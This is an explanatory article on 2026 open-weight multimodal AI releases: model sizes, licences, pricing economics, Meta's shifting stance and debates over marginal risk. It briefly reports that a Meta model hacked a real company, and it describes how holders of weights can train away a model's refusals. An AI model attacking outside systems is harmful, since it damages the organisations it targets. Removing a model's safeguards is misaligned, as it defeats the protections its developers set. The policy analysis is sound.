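# Open-weight release of large multimodal models: competitive effects and verification of efficiency claims

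## What an open-weight multimodal release contains

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Users of a closed model can only send requests to a service run by the developer or a licensed partner. In 2026 several companies published the weights of large multimodal models, which accept images, and often video or audio, as well as text. People debate whether free weights push prices down and let smaller firms enter the market, and whether they give dangerous abilities to people whom no one can supervise. They also debate the evidence, because developers make claims about performance and cost with each release, and outsiders can check some of those claims much better than others.

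The largest open-weight multimodal model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released it in July 2026. Meta followed in October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Meta calls it the most capable US open-weight model to date.

### Weights, and what a download allows

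A language model is a long calculation that turns its input into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts what comes next. It writes by making one prediction after another. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them to improve the predictions and then leaves them fixed, so copying the model requires only the weights and a description of how the layers connect.

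Kimi K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* when they appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish such files. Smaller files usually come with the weights. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released its model MiMo-V2.5 with the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a model card, which describes the design and the test results. Xiaomi also published a base version from before the last training stages, which suits people who want to do that training their own way.

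With these files and free software such as vLLM or SGLang, the owner of a copy can run the model on private machines without sending any documents off-site. She can train it further on her own data (fine-tuning). She can also compress it, study its internals or sell access to it, as far as the licence allows, and the developer cannot switch off or change her copy. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, contrasts this with closed models, which customers can use only through a paid API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another.

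In practice, hardware limits who can run these models. Kimi K3's weights take up a terabyte and a half and need a server full of data-centre chips. Dell's online catalogue, which carries Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a single compatible Dell machine, built around Nvidia's B300. Muse Spark Open needs less hardware. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it fits on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each, though that is still far more than an ordinary home computer has. People without such machines can use a host, a company that runs the model on its own hardware and sells access. When K3's weights came out, Willison counted seven providers of the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

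A fully open release includes the training data and code as well as the weights. The clearest recent example is *Molmo 3*, which the Seattle research institute Ai2 announced on 3 December 2026. Ai2 released two vision models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters. It built 11 new datasets for the project, and the second of the two training stages draws on 22.32 million distinct examples. Outsiders can search the training data for questions from a benchmark (a standard test), or retrain the models without one dataset to see what changes. They cannot do this with K3 or Muse Spark Open, whose developers offer weights, documentation and software but no training data. However, the larger Molmo 3 model has about a 350th of K3's parameters, so it is hardly a substitute for K3.

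Developers do not always distinguish between open-weight and open-source releases. Xiaomi describes the MiMo-V2.5 series as "fully open-sourced" on the basis of its released weights, tokenizer and model card. Moonshot AI calls K3 "open weight", a choice Willison approves of.

### Tokens, images and the context window

A token is the unit in which a model processes input and generates output. In text, it is a word or part of a word, and K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Developers measure input and output in tokens, and hosts charge by the token.

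To process an image, a multimodal model uses a separate network, the vision encoder, which cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network, the projector, converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes text and image patches in one sequence. Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.5 this way, with one encoder for images and another for sound. It first trained the language model on text, then adjusted the projectors until their output fitted the language model, and finally trained the whole model on mixed data. The encoder can be a tiny part of the model. K3's has 401 million parameters, about one in 7,000 of the total.

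The developer decides how many tokens an image takes. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *DeepSeek多模态模型终于来了！一张图最高只要0.001元* (2026) that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, bills at most 384 tokens per image for its vision model, or 0.001152 yuan at peak hours. At that rate, a million tokens would cover about 2,600 images. Video reaches a model as a series of still frames. At one frame a second and 384 tokens a frame, an hour of video takes 1.38 million tokens, too many for a million-token model unless the developer took fewer frames or compressed each one more.

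A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. K3's is 1,048,576, or two to the twentieth power. A million tokens is about 1,500 A4 pages, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*). Developers commonly extend the window to such lengths late in training. Xiaomi, for example, extended MiMo-V2.5's from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and then to a million during the final stages. The window is only an upper limit on input, so measuring how well a model uses material in the middle of 1,500 pages requires separate tests.

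### Experts, cache and precision

Most of the very large open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. The weights used to process a token are called the active parameters. Their number largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model, is dense, according to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*.

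Published figures for active parameters can disagree. Leung gives about 50 billion for K3, while Moonshot AI gives 104 billion on the model card. The dimensions on the card suggest why. K3 has 92 layers with experts, 896 experts in each, and 16 of those in use for any token. If each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, the usual arrangement for this type of network, it holds 33 million weights. Then:

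- all experts: 33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion, nearly the whole model
- experts in use for one token: 33 million × 16 × 92 ≈ 49 billion

The lower figure probably counts only these routed experts. Every token also passes through the attention layers, which relate it to earlier tokens, and through two shared experts per layer. These parts would account for the rest of the 104 billion. The higher figure is the right one for estimating cost.

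Long inputs place a second demand on memory. To produce each new token, a model has to relate it to all the earlier ones, and it stores intermediate results for those tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In standard designs, the cache grows in proportion to the input's length. A hypothetical model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, would need about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or roughly 246 gigabytes for one user with a million-token document. Developers of long-window models have therefore changed the attention layers to store less. K3 uses a newer mechanism in 69 of its 93 layers, and Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, combined two memory-saving kinds of attention in its latest small model, as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

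Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, sometimes at a loss of accuracy. At 16 bits, a common precision in training, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. At 4 bits it takes 1.4 terabytes, close to the 1.56 that Willison saw (the format also needs scaling factors, and some parts probably keep more bits). To limit the loss of accuracy, Moonshot AI trained K3 for 4-bit weights from the start of fine-tuning onward. Meta's pair of desktops has about a terabyte of memory in total, and 816 billion weights at 16 bits would need 1.6 terabytes, so whatever runs there stores each weight in ten bits or fewer. A host can also quantise a model further to save money, so two services that sell a model under the same name may give answers of different quality.

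### Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and their neighbours

Moonshot AI began selling access to K3 through its apps and API on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The weights arrived on 27 July, so for the first eleven days anyone testing K3 was testing Moonshot AI's service. The company also launched the successor, K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the launch date as 23 October and promises the weights by 4 November. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 but had much more of the later training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) adds that Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips, which gives owners of the weights an alternative to Nvidia.

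Moonshot AI's model card for K3 is inconsistent about which inputs the model accepts. It describes a model that understands text, images and video, but its specification table lists only text and image. The company does report scores on two video tests, so K3 evidently processes video in some form.

Meta introduced Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026 and released version 1.2 in August. According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, the open release of 15 October is based on that version, with added safety training meant to keep it safe without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Because the downloadable model differs from the one Meta had been selling, test results for one may not apply exactly to the other.

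Three more Chinese families belong with these two. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 series dates from September, and TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) describes its Pro and Flash versions as natively multimodal, meaning that image handling is built into the model rather than added separately. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, from early December, is small enough to run locally but still has a context window of more than a million tokens. DeepSeek calls its vision model experimental and published the weights in an 8-bit format.

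| Model | Parameters (active) | Inputs | Window | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | text, images, video | 1,048,576 | Kimi K3 License | Moonshot AI |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion) | text, images, audio, video | 1 million | Muse Model License | Riley |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion (42 billion) | text, images, speech, video | 1 million | MIT | Artificial Analysis |
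| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | text, images, video | over 1 million | Apache 2.0 | TechNode |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | — | text, images | — | MIT | DeepSeek |

Other American companies also release open-weight models. Meta's own benchmark table compares Muse Spark Open with two of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. On JobBench, which tests AI agents on office-type work, Riley reports scores of 61.8 for Muse Spark Open, 31.1 for Inkling and 27.2 for Nemotron. Meta chose those comparisons, but a gap of roughly two to one is large.

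### Licences

The licences on the right-hand side of the table matter as much as the sizes to a company that wants to build a business on one of these models. MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive software licences that let anyone use, change and sell the work, with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also covers patents. A start-up could download MiMo-V2.6-Pro and use it to compete with Xiaomi's own service.

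Moonshot AI has moved away from permissive licensing in steps. It released Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, in July 2025 under an MIT licence with one mild condition added. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence has a stricter new clause, quoted by Willison, for hosts, meaning firms that run a "Model as a Service" business. If a host and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, the host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

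K3's licence lowers the revenue threshold from $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, to $20 million a year. Companies above K2's threshold only had to display a line of text, whereas those above K3's must negotiate with Moonshot AI. The K3 test counts all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3, so any large cloud company that hosts models exceeds the threshold from the first day. The clause does not affect a hospital or bank that runs K3 only for its own staff, whatever its revenue.

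Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open, which it calls "limited commercial terms", are similar. Riley reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software, but a company selling it as a hosted service must reach a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Unlike the K3 clause, Meta's licence also requires products built on the model to carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open" and prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses. The restrictions on use are legal limits that nothing in the files enforces.

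Model size alone does not explain which releases carry restrictive licences. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer in August under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *muse glimmer* (2026), and wrote its own licence for a model 27 times the size. But MiMo-V2.6-Pro has a trillion parameters and an MIT licence. Both restrictive licences single out hosts, the firms best placed to undercut the developer's own paid service, and limiting that competition seems a more likely motive than size.

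Meta has also restricted use by location. Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, included the first models in Meta's older Llama family to accept images. Meta withheld the rights to these multimodal models from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there, even though the weights were online. Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models, and the text-only versions had no such restriction. Meta repeated the exclusion with Llama 4 in April 2025.

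### Three kinds of claim

When developers publish a model, they usually make three claims about it, which their announcements tend to group under words like "efficient".

On performance, Moonshot AI conceded that K3 trailed two closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that it beat the other models tested. Because the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can rerun the tests, but they may not get the same results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding work at a computer's command line, Moonshot AI reports 88.3 for K3 running inside its own agent software. Riley reports that Meta's table gives K3 85 on the same test. Developers often claim to have overtaken a competitor by a margin of about three points, and a difference in set-up can produce a gap that size with no change to the weights.

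Another claim concerns what the model cost to train. Moonshot AI claims a 2.5-fold improvement over K2 in "scaling efficiency", roughly how much ability the company gets from a given amount of computing. This ratio doesn't give the cost in dollars or chip-hours, and the weights are of limited help in checking it. They show how large the model is, but not how many tokens it was trained on or what failed runs preceded the final one. The developer has to disclose that information, as Xiaomi did when it gave 48 trillion training tokens for MiMo-V2.5.

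Anyone with the weights can directly measure how fast a model runs and how much memory it uses, but developers' figures for cost and speed need careful reading. Xiaomi says that MiMo-V2.5 matches the larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro on an internal coding test at half the cost. Its subscription plan charges one credit per token for MiMo-V2.5 and two for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so a whole task costs half as much only if both models use about the same number of tokens. Meta reports that new code for Muse Spark Open speeds up individual steps of the calculation by a factor of up to 3.95. The gain for the whole calculation is 3% on AMD's MI350 chip.

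## The arguments for and against releasing weights

### What happens to the price

Moonshot AI and Meta let almost anyone use their largest open-weight models for free but keep their toughest terms for hosts because of the economics of hosting. Once the weights are public, any firm with suitable machines can sell access to the same model. Customers get much the same answers from all of these firms, so they have little reason to pay more than the lowest price. Hosts therefore undercut each other until prices are close to the cost of serving, which covers chips, electricity, staff and an ordinary return on the money invested.

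The developer has paid for something that the hosts get free. Suppose it spent $200 million on research and training and will sell 100 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. To get its money back, it needs a margin of $2 on every million tokens:

- 100 trillion tokens = 100 million lots of a million tokens
- $200 million ÷ 100 million lots = $2 per lot

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on a model and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens. If serving costs $1 per million tokens, the developer must charge $3 per million to break even, while a company hosting the released weights can charge $1.10 and still make money. If the developer matches that price, it earns $10 million after serving costs, a twentieth of what it spent on the model. If it keeps charging $3 and loses half its sales, it must recover the $200 million from only 50 trillion tokens, which raises its break-even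 price to $5.

The developer has already spent the money by the time the hosts appear, so it does better to sell at $1.10 than not to sell. That price becomes a problem when the developer has to decide whether to spend another $200 million on the next model.

Competitors can't undercut a closed model by selling copies of it, so its price depends on how good the substitutes are. If customers think a closed model's extra quality is worth $4 per million tokens, and an open-weight rival sells for $1.10, the closed developer can charge about $5.10 at most. Releasing weights could therefore lower prices even for people who never use open-weight models.

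If this theory is right, price lists should show that different hosts charge similar prices for the same weights, and that these prices fall as more hosts enter. Closed developers should also cut prices soon after an open-weight model of similar quality appears, and cut them less where no such rival exists. Better chips and software also make models cheaper, so a price cut without that comparison proves little. The effect should be weaker for a model as large as K3, because few firms own the machines to serve it and a handful of hosts may not compete very hard.

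### How developers pay for free weights

Several companies release weights anyway, either accepting the loss or earning the money elsewhere. Complements, which are goods that people buy together, explain much of this. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. Nvidia sells the chips on which most models run, and as The State of AI points out, thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than five closed developers. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and charges for running them in its cloud. Microsoft sells closed models in its cloud and also hosts open ones there.

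Meta's complement is advertising, though it is less closely tied to the models. The trade site PPC Land puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, Meta takes in the example's $200 million in about seven and a half hours. Meta can therefore afford to give models away, but this doesn't show that giving them away sells more advertising.

Licence fees let the developer earn money on other hosts' sales as well as its own. If every host has to pay the developer a royalty of $2 per million tokens, the royalty adds to each host's cost of serving, and competition pushes the price down to $3 instead of $1. The host clauses in the K3 and Muse Spark Open licences allow Moonshot AI and Meta to ask for such terms. However, customers can switch to a royalty-free model such as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so a K3 royalty can't be much larger than what K3's extra quality is worth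 to them.

Developers can also sell access for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI did this for eleven days with K3 and planned twelve for K3.1 Pro. If the developer in the example sells its 100 trillion tokens evenly over a year, it sells 3 trillion in eleven days and earns a margin of $6 million, or 3% of the cost. To recover the full cost in that time, it would need a margin of about $66 per million tokens. Such a short head start can hardly pay for a model unless demand is concentrated heavily in the first days. It may still help, because some early customers will stay with the developer's own service out of habit or because they trust it to run the model properly.

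The remaining benefits are funding and reputation. A little-known start-up can use a strong free model to attract investors, staff and customers. K3 brought Moonshot AI this kind of attention. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its debut rattled Silicon Valley and set off an industry campaign to defend open weights. But investors eventually want income, so this route mostly postpones the question of how to earn it. If the pricing argument is right, start-ups that depend on this route should move over time towards restrictive licences, longer delays or closed models. Moonshot AI's change of licence between K2 and K3 fits that prediction, although one company is not much evidence.

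### Two formal models

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) uses a game with three players and two periods to study what a profit-seeking developer would do. An incumbent developer sells access to a model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, pays a fee per unit of use and spends effort adapting the model for its own customers. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between them.

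The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η, which stands for everything that makes the model easier to adapt: weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. In the first period, reaching application quality Q₁ costs the deployer

c · Q₁² / (1 + η)

where c is a constant, so more openness means cheaper adaptation and more use. In the second period, that same openness makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations. Against this, the deployer has learned the incumbent's model by working with it, which lowers the cost of staying. If k measures how strong this learning is, and both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays when

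k · Q₁ ≥ η

The incumbent therefore has three sensible strategies. Under Harvest, it opens the model fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot, which lets the incumbent be fairly open without losing the deployer. The table shows one case calculated with Xu and colleagues' formulas and numbers from their illustrations (revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, c = 1 and openness between 0 and 1.5).

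| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period quality | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | incumbent |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | incumbent |

Openness first falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. A developer might be very open because it has given up on keeping its customers, or because it is confident of keeping them, and an observer can't tell which from the level of openness alone. The fee and the customers' later behaviour would help distinguish the two, but Xu and colleagues warn that differences in quality or marketing could produce the same pattern.

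They also ask what happens if a government requires full openness. At k = 0.26, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it stops investing in the relationship and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period quality drops from 5.4 to 3.1, second-period quality rises slightly, and total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. The result is fragile, so it shows that a mandate could lower welfare but gives little reason to expect that it would. If k is 0.25 and the other numbers stay the same, the mandate raises welfare by about 6%. The trap exists only when k is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the analysis covers, and it can disappear if what the deployer learned on one model carries over to the next.

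The game leaves out two important factors. It holds AI model quality fixed, so it can't show whether openness discourages research spending. It also lets the incumbent set the price of access however open its model is, which rules out the rival hosts in the pricing argument. Harvest, which combines full openness with a high fee, would quickly fail if other hosts could offer the same weights. It makes more sense under a licence that restricts hosts, like K3's.

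Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, come closer to the investment question. Their generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one field. Before either spends anything, they bargain over how to split the revenue. In one of their examples, they agree that the generalist gets 80%. It then builds the model to a performance level of 21, the specialist improves it to 25, and a revenue of 25 is split into 20 and 5. Each player's profit is its share of the revenue minus its own costs:

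- generalist: δ · r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)
- specialist: (1 − δ) · r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀)

Here δ is the generalist's share, α₀ and α₁ are the performance levels before and after adaptation, r is revenue, and φ₀ and φ₁ are costs. Laufer and colleagues find that for a broad class of costs, some splits leave both players better off, even when one has much higher costs. The specialist can insist on a share because it can walk away.

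A permissive licence such as MIT removes the bargain and sets δ to zero. The generalist's profit is then minus its costs, so a developer with no other income would build nothing. This is the investment objection. It fails when income from chips, cloud or advertising, added to the first formula, makes building profitable again.

Laufer and colleagues find that when there are many specialists, each one contributes (improves the model before selling it), free-rides (sells it unchanged) or abstains. A host that only serves downloaded weights is a free-rider in this sense. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open makes much the same distinction between companies that build on the model and large companies that only resell access.

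### Power, investment and the race

Theory suggests that a few companies would dominate the market without open weights. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes the market for the most advanced models as a natural monopoly or oligopoly, in which one or a few producers can supply everyone more cheaply than many could. Early entrants have a large advantage, and one company can make models for several uses more cheaply than several companies can. The dominant producers could then extend their power into the businesses that build on their models, where competition would otherwise keep prices low. As one remedy, the paper considers regulating these producers like public utilities.

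Supporters of open weights propose competition as a remedy instead. On 24 July 2026, while some US officials were considering limits on Chinese models, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that free weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one or paying top prices for every task. They also argue that customers avoid depending on a single supplier and that rivalry spreads to chips, cloud services and applications. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The State of AI notes that many of them would gain from cheaper models, but that two signatories, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, are non-profits with no commercial stake.

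If the signatories are right, many new firms should enter hosting and applications, and customers should switch models often. The effect is probably limited to those markets. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) expect more competition in the markets that use models but little change in chips and specialised hardware, where a few suppliers dominate. If anything, having many hosts would increase demand for those suppliers' products.

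Releasing weights also spreads a less commercial kind of power, the power to decide how a model behaves. The developer of a closed model alone decides this for hundreds of millions of people, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can change its behavior. Kapoor and colleagues count this among the main benefits of openness, and they expect it to produce more varied systems that don't all fail in the same way. But release could also make failures more alike, because if thousands of products use one popular set of free weights, they all inherit its flaws. The developer also can't push a fix to copies it doesn't control.

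The objection about investment, which follows from the $200 million example, is that fewer companies will pay for training if copying removes the margin. Open developers also tend to lose the feedback that users of a closed service provide, which makes it harder to improve the next model. On the other hand, free weights make research cheaper for everyone else. To settle the matter, an observer would look at whether companies without a complementary product to sell keep funding large open models, and whether closed developers cut their training budgets as open rivals catch up.

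People who worry about a race argue that when a free model nearly matches the leading company's, that company can charge only for the months it is ahead, so it has reason to move faster and spend less time on testing. On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison summarizes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with AI that speeds up AI research. Open weights are one source of that pressure, though the employees were not writing about them in particular.

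The objection that releasing weights discourages investment partly conflicts with the objection that it speeds up the race between developers. If free weights make leading models unprofitable to build, companies should build fewer of them and the race should slow down. If companies respond by developing models faster, they are still investing. Both objections could hold for different firms, with the leaders speeding up while the others give up, but then openness would leave the market more concentrated, which is the opposite of what its supporters predict. Anyone who makes both objections should say which firms each one applies to.

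### Meta's changes of position

Meta has taken several positions in this debate within about two years. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1, a text-only model. He argued that Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as it had depended on Apple's phones. He also said that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing them didn't undercut its revenue or its ability to fund research as it would for closed developers. This is the complement argument, and it implies that releasing weights would reduce research funding at companies that have nothing else to sell.

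A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still wanted everyone to have the technology, but through Meta's products and devices.

The first Muse Spark followed in April 2026 as a closed model. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because Meta offered outside access only to selected partners in a private preview. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. With Muse Spark 1.1 in July, Zuckerberg described the aim in a post quoted by Fortune as strong multimodal models "at very low cost". Meta signed the open-weights letter later that month, while its own best model was closed.

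In an essay published on 10 August, Zuckerberg called concentration the biggest AI risk. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that it appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Meta released the weights of the small Muse Glimmer with the essay and announced a plan to open Muse Spark 1.2. According to Fortune, Zuckerberg also presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. He promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

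When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it listed Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius and Together AI among the services offering the model, so customers could choose between hosts from the first day. But the larger hosts need Meta's agreement, so this openness is more commercial than the kind Zuckerberg defended in 2024, when he said Meta had no interest in selling access.

Safety and principle may have played a part in these changes, but Meta's competitive position explains most of the timing at least as well. Meta closed its models when it was rebuilding its AI division and hoped to catch up with the leaders. It opened one again after K3, a free model, came close to the leaders, which made a closed model in second or third place less valuable. If this explanation is right, Meta would keep a model closed if it had a clear lead and release the weights of models that others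 had matched. Releasing the weights of its best model while it was ahead would be evidence against this explanation.

### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot undo a release. Even if Hugging Face takes down the page, copies stay on people's disks and can spread from there. Signatories to the Microsoft-led letter admit this too. They accept that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think that justifies a ban.

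If a developer waits three months to release a model that proves harmless, people lose three months of use. If it releases a model that proves dangerous, the harm can continue for as long as anyone runs a copy. This difference favours waiting for more evidence whenever the developer expects to learn something important. It is a weak reason to wait if no tests are planned, or if a rival will publish an equivalent model next week. Meta released Muse Spark Open with detailed safety results in the model card and promised that the full evaluation report would follow soon, so any surprise in that report would come too late to affect the release.

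The developer also can't monitor for misuse, block customers or filter requests as it can with a closed model, and anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a capable team could get it to do after further training, rather than only by the version they tested. Its authors are from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer that releases open-weight models.

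The size of the largest models offers some protection, because few criminals have the machines or skills to retrain K3. But Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, so ordinary users can download it instead of retraining the model themselves. They still need hardware or a careless host to run it, so the protection lasts longer for a model of K3's size than for one that fits on a laptop.

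Closed models are not perfectly safe either. Developers can misjudge who their customers are, and some sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to weaken the safeguards. The harm from a release is therefore the harm a bad actor could do with the model, minus what the same person could do without the release.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Zuckerberg used the idea in his 2024 letter when he proposed comparing a model's help with what a person could quickly find through a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a six-step procedure and applied it to two cases, with quite different results.

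| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the attackers | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
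| 3. Defences without open models | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take images down; the software is widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known successful use by attackers | Models tuned to depict specific people; documented victims |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems | Models run on phones and laptops, so recalling them is not feasible |
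| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in them | Already-released models remain in misuse |
| Result | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six did not show, on their own, that open models had made society less safe, though they were careful not to call the studies wrong. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses without examining whether the same information is on the internet, or whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back.

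The procedure has held up better than some of its results. The low result for software flaws dates from February 2024 and depended on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change much as models improved. By August 2026, a model had hacked a real company. Both the assumption and the result need retesting with each generation of models.

The choice of baseline can determine how much risk a release appears to add, even before anyone runs a test. A strong open model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with the best closed model. The second comparison is valid only if attackers can really use the closed model for the same purpose despite its monitoring and refusals. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring against both existing tools and closed models, then matching the effort to the result, with the most intensive testing and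 an outside audit for a release that surpasses the best closed models and lighter checks for one well below them.

### Small risks that add up

A developer who follows the procedure can still contribute to a bad outcome. Drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable.

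Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks a year with existing tools, and that each new open model raises the current number by 5%. A regulator that blocks only releases that add more than 10% to the current number would allow every one, and after 20 releases there would be about 265 attacks a year (100 × 1.05²⁰). This happens because each released model becomes part of the "existing tools" against which the regulator judges the next. If the regulator had kept the original 100 attacks as its baseline, the second release would have exceeded the limit, with a total increase of 10.25%.

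If two companies have equally capable models ready, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, because the other's will be out anyway. Both publish, and the risk goes up even though neither company's release added any by its own account. One company can't solve this problem alone, which is why people who take it seriously tend to want common rules.

The objection depends on each release adding something new. Twenty models that all explain the same chemistry are not twenty times as dangerous as one, and defences improve during the same period. The cumulative risk may therefore be much smaller than the sum of the individual risks, but only measurements over several years can show whether it is. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed the point at which a release becomes too risky.

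Supporters of openness reply that this counts only one side. Kapoor and colleagues say themselves that their procedure can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits or the cost of holding back. The benefits they and others name are fairly concrete:

- Hospitals and banks can use the model on confidential records without sending them to anyone.
- Outside researchers can study the model's internals, and can repeat an experiment years later. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce.
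- Security teams can adapt a model to their own systems and keep using it during an attack without depending on a supplier.

The benefits of releasing a model's weights, like the risks, should be judged by what the release adds to the open models already available. If a hospital already runs an open model that is nearly as good, the new one brings only a small improvement. But if small risks can add up over many releases, so can small benefits. The comparison then depends on which grows faster and on how the harm is distributed, because a steady benefit to many hospitals is hard to weigh against a small chance of a catastrophe.

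The two sides disagree most directly about defence. The signatories of the July letter hold that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published three days later, he agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition for at least some uses, and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he argued that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus from common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

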